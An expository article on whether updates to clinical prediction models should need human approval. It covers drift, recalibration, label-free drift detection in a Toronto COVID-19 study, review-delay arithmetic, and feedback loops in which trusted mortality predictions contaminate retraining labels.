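# Human Review of Automatic Retraining in Clinical AI

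## How clinical models are updated and where human review fits

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate a risk, such as the chance of dying after an operation or of needing intensive care by tomorrow. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients, and a hospital then runs it on new ones. Over the years, patients, treatments and record-keeping change, and the model's estimates drift away from actual outcomes. Somebody then has to update the model or switch it off. Software can already do much of the updating. It can monitor for errors, fit a new version to recent records and put that version into use. The open question is whether a named person should have to approve each new version before it reaches patients.

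### An early warning score

eCARTv5 is an early warning score for adults on general hospital wards, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared for use. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, built it from 901,491 admissions at seven hospitals. The model takes 97 inputs, among them age, vital signs, blood results and nurses' chart entries. The most influential is the patient's highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours. Each time staff record a new observation, the software computes a score from 0 to 100. A score of 93 or more counts as moderate risk and 97 or more as high risk, and either can serve as the threshold for an alert.

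To check the model or refit it, developers need to know what happened to each patient. The recorded outcome, or label, is a transfer from the ward to intensive care, or a death on the ward, within 24 hours of a score. (For the original fitting, they used eight-hour blocks.) A transfer requires a doctor to judge that the patient needs intensive care and a bed to be free, so the label measures hospital practice as well as illness.

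A small table of 1,000 ward patients, each counted once, illustrates the usual performance figures. About 50 of the patients will deteriorate, close to the rate in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, where 4.6% of 362,926 hospital stays included a transfer to intensive care or a death on the ward. The other numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The last column adds up the risks the model predicted for the patients in each row.

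| Score | Patients | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Deteriorations predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (alert) | 125 | 30 | 95 | 45 |
| Middle | 275 | 12 | 263 | 18 |
| Low | 600 | 8 | 592 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 75 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flags, 30 out of 50 or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of the other patients whom it flags, 95 out of 950 or 10%. Ward staff instead experience the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct, 30 out of 125 or 24%.

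AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. In this table, 50 patients deteriorated and 950 did not, which gives 47,500 pairs of one patient from each group. The deteriorating patient had the higher score in 38,125 of those pairs, counting each tie as half, so the AUROC is 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration measures how closely the predicted risks match what happened. The model predicted 75 deteriorations, but there were 50. Multiplying every predicted risk by two thirds would correct the total but leave the AUROC at 0.80, because the patients' ranking would not change.

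A model's risk estimates can therefore become badly wrong while its AUROC remains good. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUROC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Such errors matter most where doctors act at a fixed level of risk. If the rule is to offer a prostate biopsy at a 10% risk of high-grade cancer, a model that overestimates risk will lead to many unnecessary biopsies.

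For comparison, eCARTv5 had an AUROC of 0.834 in past records from 21 other hospitals. At a threshold of 93, its sensitivity was 51.8% and its positive predictive value, calculated per score rather than per patient, was 9.0%.

### What changes, and what only seems to

Statisticians classify drift by what changes in the data, where x is a patient's inputs and y is the outcome. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes, but the risk for given inputs, P(y|x), stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, which changes P(y), but patients who have it look the same as before. This can happen when a disease model built in ordinary times is used during an outbreak. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome,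 P(y|x), changes. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical hospital that adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, after which the same medication history is associated with a different later blood pressure.

Changes in hospital policy can cause concept shift as easily as changes in medicine. Guan and colleagues mention a pneumonia model that failed at a new hospital, which analysts linked to a different policy on admission to intensive care. An early warning score whose label includes transfers to intensive care is vulnerable to the same problem.

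A fall in AUROC does not show which kind of shift has happened, or even whether the model is the cause. Van Calster and colleagues point out that similar patients are harder to rank by risk. If a ward starts taking a narrower range of patients, the AUROC will probably drop even when every predicted risk is correct.

Scores can also get worse because of a fault in the data feed rather than drift in the patients. If a software upgrade moved breathing rate to a new field in the record and nobody redirected the feed, eCARTv5 would still produce scores, but they would be less accurate, because it carries forward a patient's last known value or treats the input as missing. The developers discard physiologically impossible readings, which can catch a misplaced decimal point but not an empty field. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, warn that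 backend problems can look like decay in a model that is still accurate. The right response is to repair the feed, because retraining would fit the new version to broken data, and that version could then become inaccurate when the feed was fixed.

### Ways to change a model

The smallest change is to adjust the alert threshold without changing the model. Raising the eCARTv5 threshold from 93 to 97 lowers sensitivity from 51.8% to 38.6% and raises the positive predictive value from 9.0% to 14.2%. A hospital can work out how many alerts a new threshold will produce from recent scores alone, but it needs labels to know how many deteriorations the threshold will miss.

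Recalibration comes next. In its common form it replaces each predicted risk using

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk),

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. Changing only a (the intercept) moves all risks up or down together; changing b (the slope) as well spreads them out or pulls them in. The order of patients stays the same as long as b is positive. If the alert depends on a fixed level of risk, though, recalibration still changes who gets flagged. This takes recent patients with known outcomes, but not very many, since there are only one or two numbers to estimate.

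Refitting re-estimates all of a model's weights. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* compares this with smaller updates to a model that predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery. Changing the intercept from −2.465 to −3.119 roughly halved every patient's odds. Changing the slope too multiplied every weight by about 1.34. The full refit changed the model much more. Open-chest surgery had raised the predicted risk in the original (a weight of 0.497) but now lowered it (−0.917), and the weight for chronic kidney disease increased tenfold. Yet the AUROC rose only from 0.694 to 0.703, well within the margin of error. A surgeon shown the new weights would want to know why open-chest surgery had become protective, a question that the AUROC alone would give no reason to ask.

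Refitting a model needs far more data than recalibrating it, and can make predictions much worse when data are scarce. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) used six years of US lung transplant data to test quarterly updates to a model of death within a year of surgery. Each quarter had on average 456 patients and 60 deaths, from which a refit had to estimate 15 parameters. Without updates, the model had an AUROC of 0.603 and a calibration slope of 0.791. (A slope of 1 is ideal; near 0, differences in predicted risk barely correspond to differences in actual risk.) Recalibrating the intercept gave 0.605 and 0.758, with a smaller average squared error than no update. Quarterly refitting gave 0.570 and 0.021. When each refit used eight quarters of patients instead of one, the figures recovered to 0.602 and 0.761,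 so the poor results came more from too little data than from refitting itself. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* finds that no method performed best across earlier studies. The best choice depended on sample size and event rate, among other things.

Adding inputs takes still more work, because someone has to build a data feed for the new variable and staff must have recorded it for enough past patients. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* presents a British model for patients who have a narrowed heart artery opened. It anticipates that later versions will add risk factors, and proposes monitoring poorly recorded ones, such as kidney function, until the data improve. Davis and colleagues say that automated surveillance cannot support this kind of change without the people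 who use the model.

Online learning, in which the model changes continually as labelled cases arrive, is hard to place on this scale. Each change may be tiny, such as an adjustment to the recalibration intercept, but there may be no pause between changes for anyone to review them. Online learning also needs a steady stream of labels, and Feng and colleagues caution that many online methods have weak performance guarantees or none. Where guarantees exist, they often cover average performance over several years, so a model could meet them and still perform badly for a month or for one group of patients. Models fitted only to the newest data can also lose what they learned from older cases, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

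Methods that use labels can't be applied until the outcomes are known, which takes a day for an early warning score, commonly 30 days for surgical models, and a year for the lung transplant model. The transplant study therefore somewhat favors updating, because it updated the model on patients from one quarter and tested it on the next, when a hospital using the model live would not yet have known who had survived. Feng and colleagues suggest also monitoring an earlier outcome, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. Fast labels can still mislead if an alert leads to treatment that prevents the event, because the correct warning is then recorded as a false alarm (a feedback loop).

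### The update cycle

An update has eight steps: monitoring, triggering, diagnosis, building, testing, approval, release and, if the update goes wrong, rollback. A hospital can automate any step without automating the next.

Monitoring is a routine task for software, which compares predictions with outcomes as they arrive or tracks the inputs while outcomes are pending. For the trigger, Feng and colleagues use control charts, a method from manufacturing. A control chart tracks a running statistic and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit, which the analyst sets to keep false alarms rare. In their simulation of a blood pressure model, the alarm came five patients after the shift.

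Diagnosing the cause of an alarm is harder to automate. The cause may be a new treatment guideline, a changed laboratory method or a different kind of patient, and the evidence is often in a memo or someone's memory. Guan and colleagues criticize most correction methods for applying the same fix whatever the cause. They also describe an early system, H-LLM, in which a language model proposes causes and remedies, so this step may soon be automated.

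Software builds and tests a candidate update. The dispute is over approval, which a hospital can leave to a human reviewer or to an acceptance test (a fixed statistical rule). Release is a technical operation, and so is rollback, provided someone has kept the old version and the old data connections working. Rollback is limited because it restores a model that someone had a reason to replace.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, show how much of the updating process can run unattended. They used 1,739,666 surgical cases from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to model death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. Software tracked each model's calibration and raised an alarm when it worsened. It then selected a window of recent patients and either left the model unchanged or applied one of three forms of recalibration. Over ten years, the software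 made twelve updates: two to the mortality model, six to the readmission model and four to the pneumonia model. It ran on past records, so the updates did not affect any patient's care.

Calibration, the measure the software was tracking, recovered, but results on other measures were mixed. The readmission model ended with lower sensitivity than it had at the start. Updating the pneumonia model improved calibration more for men, who made up about 91% of cases, than for women, and in later years the calibration gap between the sexes was wider than in the model that was not updated. Updating narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women in the readmission model but did not narrow it in the pneumonia model.

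A committee might not have done better, because it would probably have approved all twelve updates if it had seen the same whole-population figures. Software can compute separate figures for men and women if someone asks for them, but someone has to decide which groups to check and how much sensitivity to give up for better calibration. They can decide this once, when designing the test, or again at every update.

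### Reviewing a prediction and reviewing an update

Human oversight in medicine often refers to a doctor or nurse considering each prediction before acting on it. In the blood pressure example, the clinician gets an alert that pressure will fall below 65 mmHg within 15 minutes and decides whether to give fluids or drugs. The hospital team that Feng and colleagues call an AI-QI (quality improvement) unit instead decides whether to change the model that produces all the alerts.

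Checking individual predictions does not replace reviewing model updates. A nurse who dismisses a false alarm protects that patient but does not change the model. She also cannot see from the bedside that predicted risks have gradually risen by half across the hospital; Feng and colleagues note that detecting a sustained shift generally requires a stream of cases, not single ones. When the model fails to flag a patient, she has no alert to question. Clinicians do sometimes notice that a tool has become useless and complain. Model maintenance has long relied on these complaints, but they come after the tool has been giving poor advice for a while. The human review gate covers only updates, so a hospital could have a clinician check every prediction and still retrain its model automatically each night, or have people review each update without checking every prediction.

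### Two ways to harm patients

The case for fast, automatic updating starts from the problems an outdated model can cause. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied the Care Assessment Needs score, which estimates the 90-day risk of hospitalisation or death for more than five million US veterans. Among veterans the score flagged, the share who were hospitalised or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2020, with an estimated 18,288 additional false positives. The AUROC remained stable. Because the score informs case management and a quality measure for palliative care, the likely harm is that attention goes to the wrong people. Kolla and colleagues did not measure injury to patients.

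It is less clear that retraining would have fixed this. The model flags the tenth of veterans it ranks highest, whatever their actual risk. Over the same years, the rate of the outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the model still caught just under half of the people who had it. If fewer people fall ill and the model still flags a tenth of the population, false positives have to rise unless the ranking improves. This accounts for nearly all of the increase, and a different threshold would have prevented most of it. Automatic refitting misses this kind of problem, which a diagnosis would find.

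A bad update, however, can harm patients. In the United States, a model that predicts survival after lung transplant helps decide who gets donor lungs. If someone had released the quarterly refits from Schnellinger's study without checking them, differences in predicted survival would have been almost meaningless, and the wrong patients could have moved up the list. A simple acceptance test on calibration would also have stopped those refits, so this example supports checking updates but does not by itself show that a person should do it.

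Those who favour automation can also argue that human reviewers are slow and scarce. Guan and colleagues hold that manual oversight "is no longer sufficient" for systems this complex, and Feng and colleagues say one benefit of continual updating is that fewer patients are exposed to a poorly performing model. How much human review would delay updates depends on how often they come. Twelve updates to three models in ten years would hardly burden a committee. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a kidney injury model that stayed better calibrated over six years with one retraining and two recalibrations than with yearly retraining. A hospital with a hundred models, or with a model that learns online, would give a committee far more to review. The effect of a delay also depends on how soon outcomes are known. If they take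 a year to arrive, two more weeks for a committee matter little, but for an early warning score in the first weeks of an epidemic, those two weeks could mean hundreds of missed or needless alerts.

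## Hospital prediction during COVID-19: updates triggered by detected drift

Within weeks, the COVID-19 pandemic changed who was in hospital, which makes it a good test of whether software should update a model without waiting for a committee. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) provide probably the best evidence that it should, in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*. Using records from seven Toronto hospitals, they built software that checks for drift without using patient outcomes and retrains a mortality model when it detects any. They report that the updated model outperformed an unchanged one during the pandemic. However, they only simulated the updates on past patients' records and never used them in live care.

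### Decay in models that nobody updates

The Toronto team had good reason to expect their model to decay. Van Calster and colleagues describe an older study of acute kidney injury, in which Davis and colleagues fitted several kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, to data from patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, then tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at around 0.75, but every model, including the neural networks, increasingly overestimated the risk as the injury's incidence fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Over the same years the patients got older, more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer, and doctors prescribed various drugs more often.

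A model can also decay because a hospital changes its record-keeping. Nestor and colleagues (2019) studied a change of record system, and Subasri and colleagues cite their work among the evidence that models generalise poorly over time. *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed several clinical AI systems after deployment. Calibration worsened before AUROC did. The decline was associated with missing inputs, late data and changes in which inputs were available, and these problems often appeared before it. Its association with changes in pat
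demographics and outcome rates was weaker and less consistent. Retraining is often the wrong remedy for such data faults.

### The Toronto model

The study covers 143,049 adults who spent at least 24 hours on general internal medicine wards between January 2010 and August 2020. Their average age was 68. The model estimated each patient's chance of dying in hospital within the next two weeks, first a day after admission and then every 24 hours. Its 91 inputs included laboratory tests, blood transfusions, imaging reports and administrative details. The model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network suited to sequences, and used up to six days of daily averages.

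The researchers trained the model on data from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019 and 2020. In the test data, its AUROC was 0.87 for patients with infectious diseases and 0.86 for those with circulatory diseases. It was lower for patients with tumours, at 0.77, and for a group made up mainly of people in palliative care, at 0.75.

Monitoring such a model by its errors is slow. Each outcome takes two weeks to arrive, and because most patients survive, it takes many outcomes to distinguish a rise in errors from chance. The team therefore wanted an alarm that used only the model's inputs.

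### Detecting drift without outcomes

Their detector has two parts. The first comes from the black box shift estimator, which *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces with a pneumonia example. A clinic trains a model in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for months the model labels about 0.1% of patients positive. In January it labels 5% positive. Since the model is the same, the mix of patients must have changed. The clinic wants to know how many of them really have pneumonia before doctors have confirmed any diagnoses.

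With two possible outcomes, the calculation needs one equation:

share flagged = sensitivity × q + false positive rate × (1 − q),

where q is the current rate of the outcome. The early warning score in the table of 1,000 ward patients above flagged 60% of those who deteriorated and 10% of those who did not. With 5% of patients deteriorating, it flagged 12.5% of the ward. If it flags 15% next month, solving the equation gives q = 10%. A small rise in alerts would mean that deterioration had doubled.

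For more than two outcomes, Lipton and colleagues solve the matrix version, C w = μ. C contains the frequency of each combination of predicted and true outcome in the original data, μ is the share of new patients predicted to have each outcome, and w is the ratio of each outcome's new frequency to its old one. The method works even if the model is biased or badly calibrated, but it fails if the model's predictions do not distinguish the outcomes, because C then has no inverse.

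The calculation assumes label shift, in which only the outcome rate changes. Suppose instead that the deterioration rate stays at 5%, but a new way of measuring breathing raises the false positive rate from 10% to 12.6%. The score would again flag 15% of patients, and the equation would again give a doubled deterioration rate, even though the actual rate had not changed.

Subasri and colleagues use the estimator only to reduce the data, replacing each patient's 91 inputs over several days with the model's predicted probability. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under label shift, the outcome rate has changed if and only if the distribution of predictions has changed, so comparing old and new predictions is enough to detect a change in the rate. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways of compressing data before testing for drift. On two image datasets,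 using a trained classifier's outputs worked best, and it often worked even when the label shift assumption was false.

The second part, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test, decides whether the new predictions differ from the old ones by more than chance. It starts by measuring the similarity of two predictions, a and b, as exp(−(a − b)²/σ). This is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls, and Rabanser and colleagues take the median distance between points. Then

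MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

If the average is 0.8 within each group and 0.8 between them, the result is zero. If the average between the groups is 0.7 instead, the result is 0.2.

To find out whether 0.2 is large, the software pools all the patients, randomly splits them into two groups and recalculates the difference, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give a difference at least as large as the original one.

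The team chose this combination after comparing it with others on artificial drift, which they created by adding random noise or swapping inputs. To simulate live monitoring, they ran the test daily on patients from the latest 14 days. They got the best results by sampling 1,000 encounters and raising an alarm at a p-value below 0.01.

Testing every day produces false alarms even at that threshold. If nothing had changed during the simulation's 550 days, chance would have set off the alarm on five or six of them. The false alarms would probably cluster, because consecutive 14-day windows share 13 days.

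### Shifts the detector found

Besides shifts during the pandemic, the researchers tested for differences between hospitals and between groups of patients. They found a significant shift when a model trained at community hospitals was used at academic hospitals, but not the reverse. Patients under 65 differed from the rest, and the difference grew at younger ages. Patients from nursing homes also differed from other patients. The researchers found no significant shift between men and women.

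The detector responded to some changes in laboratory testing but not others. At one hospital, it found shifts when the numbers of BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) changed. After these shifts, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease dropped by 0.12. The BNP change also came with a drop of 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. But when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage, the detector found no shift. A committee that relied on the hospital's list of equipment changes would probably have spent time reviewing the troponin test, and might never have learned that doctors were ordering fewer D-dimer tests.

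The test found no shift when the team compared the whole pandemic period with the years before it. With the 14-day window, it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. An abrupt change can disappear in an average over several months, so what the software can detect depends on the length of the window. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, similarly found that detection depends heavily on sample size and on the patients' characteristics.

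Subasri and colleagues call these shifts harmful because the model performed worse after them. They established this from the outcomes, which they had for every patient. A hospital running the detector live would get the alarm weeks before it learned of any harm.

### Updating on an alarm or on a schedule

The researchers compared three policies for updating the model with not updating it. One policy retrained the model at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The other two retrained it only after a drift alarm, using either patients from the last 7 to 270 days or all patients to date. Updating after an alarm performed better than updating on a schedule, but the size of the advantage appears only in a supplementary graph.

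They report the best results from updating every 120 days on data from the previous 60 days, a window they chose to allow for late outcomes. Training for longer on the new data made the model overfit and lose what it had learned from earlier patients. Retraining on all encounters worked better than retraining only on those the model had predicted correctly or had predicted to end in death.

The 120-day interval weakens the comparison because none of the fixed schedules was longer than 60 days. Updating after alarms may have performed better partly because it led to fewer updates. The lung transplant study by Schnellinger and colleagues showed how much frequent refitting on small samples can harm a model. A fixed 120-day schedule would have been a fairer comparison and simpler for a hospital to run.

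The paper reports that drift-triggered updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with the unchanged model (p = 0.007). A gain that large is hard to believe because the unchanged model would have needed an AUROC of 0.56 or less, hardly better than chance. The paper reports AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for that model across five diagnostic groups in data from 2019 and 2020, and training on all seven hospitals together gained only 0.04. The unchanged model's performance may have collapsed for a few weeks in spring 2020, or the figure may be a misprint. It seems safer to conclude that updating helped than to estimate by how much.

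The researchers also tuned the interval, the data window and the alarm threshold. Their evaluation ran to the last day of their data, so they had no later period in which to check whether the same settings would keep working. They say that other hospitals would need to find their own settings, and that only prospective testing can show the long-term effects. The simulation also could not include the model's influence on care, because it used old records of patients whose treatment the model had not affected.

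### The case for releasing updates automatically

Using an alarm to start retraining does not settle who approves the updated model. The Toronto study is relevant mainly because the shift it detected happened within a single month, so a committee that meets monthly might have approved an update for the first wave after the wave had passed. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* points out that a model trained on COVID-19 patients from before vaccination would dangerously overestimate deaths once most people had the vaccine. A hospital would therefore have needed one update when the disease arrived and another after vaccination, at times nobody could have scheduled in advance. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) at Northwell Health in New York also developed models for hospitalised COVID-19 patients that monitor and update themselves, described in *Development and validation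 of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*.

Fast detection does not guarantee a fast repair, however. If the alarm went off in mid-April, a 60-day window would reach back to mid-February and include many patients who came to hospital before the first wave. The two-week outcomes of the newest patients, who were the reason for the alarm, would still be unknown. Automatic release removes the wait for a committee, but retraining on these patients would still have to wait for their outcomes.

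The other main argument is scale. Interviewees in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* commonly reported that models drifted, and Guan and colleagues call for systems that correct themselves. But a hospital that tested 40 models every day at the Toronto threshold would get about 146 false alarms a year even if nothing changed. Few hospitals could investigate all of those properly, and retraining after every one would replace models that had nothing wrong with them. A stricter alarm would be better, for instance one that requires several days of drift in a row.

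At one update every 120 days, the 18-month Toronto simulation could include only four or five, few enough for a person to review each one. The argument that human review doesn't scale is therefore stronger for investigating alarms than for approving updates.

Software also applies the same threshold every day and at every hospital, regardless of the hospital's size or reputation, whereas a committee's decision may depend on who came to the meeting. But this consistency means a badly chosen rule will cause the same mistake at every site.

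### What waiting costs

The harm from delaying an update for review depends on numbers that no hospital in these studies measured, but a hypothetical example can show which ones matter. Suppose that during an epidemic a group of hospitals has 500 ward patients a week, 50 of whom will deteriorate. The deployed model used to flag 30 of those 50, but since the shift it has flagged only 20. A good update would bring the number back to 30. Each week of delay therefore means ten more missed warnings, so a two-week review means 20.

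The hospitals lose more than that before any review begins. If collecting enough outcomes and retraining takes five weeks, they will have lost 50 warnings by then.

Lipton and colleagues' method could shorten this part of the wait. If the estimated deterioration rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, developers can retrain immediately on old records, giving each patient who deteriorated a weight of 2 and every other patient a weight of 0.95. This helps only if the assumption behind the estimate is true, and it may well be false for a new disease, whose patients may look different from earlier ones.

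Suppose a bad update flags only ten of the 50 patients, and that without a review the staff take eight weeks to notice and roll it back. They would receive 80 fewer warnings than if they had kept the deployed model. If reviewers always recognise a bad update, a two-week review breaks even when one update in five is bad, because delaying four good updates by two weeks also loses 80 warnings. A two-day review breaks even at about one in 29. If reviewers catch only half of the bad updates, the two-week review is worthwhile only when more than a third of updates are bad.

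On these numbers, a quick review is easy to justify, but a slow one is hard to justify unless retraining often goes wrong. Missed warnings are only a rough measure of harm, since nurses and doctors will notice some of these patients anyway. The example also leaves out an automatic test that could reject the worst updates within minutes. If such a test left few bad updates for people to find, even a two-day review might lead to more missed warnings than it prevented.

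### Shifts that do no harm

Automatic retraining assumes, not always correctly, that drift is a sign of trouble and that newer data will fix it. Rabanser and colleagues note that data shift constantly and that the changes are often benign. Effective care can also set off a drift alarm by changing what happens to patients.

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested both assumptions on business data from the pandemic. Eight models predicted details of supply-chain orders, such as the payment terms. Each gave a set of possible answers that should have included the right one about 90% of the time. Lee trained them on records from before February 2020, set their error margins on the following months and tested them on orders from after July. Three standard measures, including MMD, detected drift in all eight tasks, but the share of sets that included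 the right answer fell by 77 percentage points in the worst task and by only 0.1 in the best. The amount of measured drift barely predicted which tasks would fail, with a rank correlation of at most 0.19.

Eight tasks are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The tests were also very sensitive, because even the smaller test sets had about 89,000 records, enough to detect differences too small to matter in practice. For one of the measures, Lee counted anything above 0.002 as drift, although the usual threshold is 0.1. A hospital that tests 1,000 encounters at a time would miss many trivial shifts, so its alarms might be somewhat more likely to indicate a shift that matters. The result is still a reason not to treat a small p-value as a measure of how much damage drift has done.

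How badly a model failed depended more on how it worked. Models that relied heavily on a single input tended to fail worst, although two of the five most reliant held up much better than the rest. In two of the severe failures, the dominant input was the sales document number, and later orders had new numbers. Someone reading the list of inputs could have questioned this before deployment.

Lee then retrained the three worst models every quarter. One regained 19 percentage points, another regained 15.5, and the third rose from 0% to 2.2%. Each result comes from a single run, and none of the gains was statistically significant after correction for testing three tasks. If hospital models behave similarly, some alarms will lead to an update that repairs nothing, even though the dashboard shows that the system responded.

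To identify harmful drift, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell new cases from old ones, then asking an expert to label the cases it most confidently identifies as new. If the deployed model gets many of these wrong, the drift is probably harmful. This would suit a model that reads X-rays, because a radiologist can label an image the same day. It doesn't help much with the Toronto model, because experts can't know in advance which patients will die within two weeks.

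Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to detect model failures without an expert. Their method learns a range of plausible settings for the model's final layer and uses them to generate many slightly different versions of the model. For each batch of patients, it measures how often each version disagrees with the main model and records the highest rate. It first does this on many batches of ordinary patients to learn how much disagreement is normal. Once the model is in use, a batch raises an alarm if its disagreement is higher than, for example, 95% of the normal batches. The versions should agree about familiar patients and disagree about those for whom the training data gave little guidance, where mistakes are more likely. The team tested the method on several datasets, including one for predicting death within 14 days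 among general medicine patients, and reports few false alarms from harmless shifts. The method's mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions about the kind of shift.

All these label-free alarms work only from the inputs, so they can miss a change in risk that the inputs don't reflect. Suppose a mortality model has no record of vaccination. A vaccinated patient with the same age, blood results and scans as an unvaccinated one gets the same predicted risk, even though the real risk is lower. If the mix of recorded inputs stays the same, so do the predictions, and neither MMD nor the disagreement method will raise an alarm. The hospital will discover the error only when it compares the predictions with actual deaths.

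## Intensive care simulations: wrong predictions that become training labels

Comparing a model's predictions with actual deaths is a sound check only if the predictions did not help cause those deaths, and in intensive care they might. Many patients there die after doctors decide to limit or stop treatment, and doctors base that decision largely on how likely they think the patient is to survive. A model that predicts death can influence this judgement and so change the outcomes that developers later use to retrain it.

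*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) described an early example of the problem. A system predicts that certain cancer patients will do badly, their doctors choose palliative over curative treatment, and the results reinforce the prediction. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) moved the example to intensive care and simulated repeated retraining. In its worst case, a model that is never updated ends up better than one retrained every year.

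### How a survivor becomes a recorded death

Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. The doctors trust it and switch to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure, and the patient dies. The hospital records a death, so the model appears to have been right. The prediction has contaminated the label, but anyone who checks the chart will find no clerical error, because the patient did die.

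In the simulation, the opposite mistake still produces a correct label, because a patient whom the model wrongly expects to survive gets full treatment and dies anyway. The simulation also leaves out cases where a correct warning leads to life-saving treatment, which would make the warning look false. Its feedback loop can therefore only add deaths to the record.

Adam and colleagues used 31,269 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital. The stays lasted at least 48 hours and took place between 1996 and 2019, with a mortality of about 10%. The models had 47 inputs, mostly vital signs and blood results. The simulation starts with a model fitted to early patients and a threshold that gives a chosen false positive rate, usually 20%. When a new batch of patients arrives, the software computes a prediction for each one. It then draws a random number to decide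 whether the doctor trusts the model. The trust parameter, γ, is the probability that the doctor does. If the model predicted death, the patient survived and the doctor trusted the model, the software changes the recorded outcome to death. Otherwise it leaves the outcome unchanged.

The software then updates the model on the altered batch. Before the next batch arrives, it resets the threshold so that the false positive rate, measured on the original training data and the altered batch together, returns to 20%. A separate group of test patients keeps its real outcomes throughout, so the researchers can see damage to the model that a hospital could not.

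### One round by hand

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would die under ordinary care. A model with a 20% false positive rate would flag 180 of the 900 who would survive. With full trust (γ = 1), all 180 false alarms become recorded deaths. With the 100 other deaths, recorded mortality is 28%. With half trust, 90 false alarms become recorded deaths, and recorded mortality is 19%.

The table compares the same predictions with the outcomes under ordinary care and with the outcomes the hospital would record. The AUROC row treats the alert as a yes or no.

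| | Ordinary care | Recorded, half trust | Recorded, full trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 10% | 19% | 28% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 79% | 86% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 11% | 0% |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 63% | 100% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Every measure of the model's accuracy improves because the model has done harm.

Resetting the threshold then raises the real false positive rate. At full trust, the 720 remaining survivors all scored below the threshold, so the recorded false positive rate is zero. If the software uses only these new patients, it will lower the threshold until it flags 20% of the 720, which is 144 people. The model would then flag these 144 as well as the first 180, or 324 of every 900 patients who could survive, a real false positive rate of 36%. If retraining leaves the order of patients unchanged, the rate rises to 49% and then 59% in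 the next two rounds, and keeps rising towards 100%.

Older data slow this down. If the software pools the new patients with 1,000 earlier ones whose care the model did not affect, the first reset gives 28% instead of 36%. If every reset uses the same half-and-half mix, the rate levels off at 33%. Using only new patients at half trust gives the same figures, because both approaches remove half of the potential contamination.

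### Updated models against a model left alone

Adam and colleagues first compared two random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. They trained one on data from 1996 and 1997 and never changed it, and they updated the other every year. The updated forest had a much higher AUROC without the feedback loop, but the unchanged forest did better with it. A hospital that faces this loop has no safe default, because leaving the model unchanged gives up the accuracy that updates without the loop would have brought.

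They also compared ways of updating a logistic regression model. The false positive rate rose fastest when each update took a single small step using only the latest batch. Refitting fully on the past year alone was also among the worst methods. The rate rose least when updates used the original training data and everything since. This contradicts the advice of Nestor and colleagues, who found that refitting on the past year adapted fastest after the same hospital changed its record system. The 60-day window that worked well in the Toronto simulation would quickly discard clean labels in a hospital where doctors acted on the predictions.

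In a further test, the researchers shuffled the patients so that the years no longer mattered. They trained a logistic regression on 10% of the patients, used 70% for up to 50 updates and kept 20% for testing. The AUROC stayed steady while the false positive rate kept rising. The feedback loop was stronger when the researchers kept the threshold fixed than when they reset it, presumably because a model trained on inflated mortality predicts higher risks for everyone, so more patients exceed a fixed threshold.

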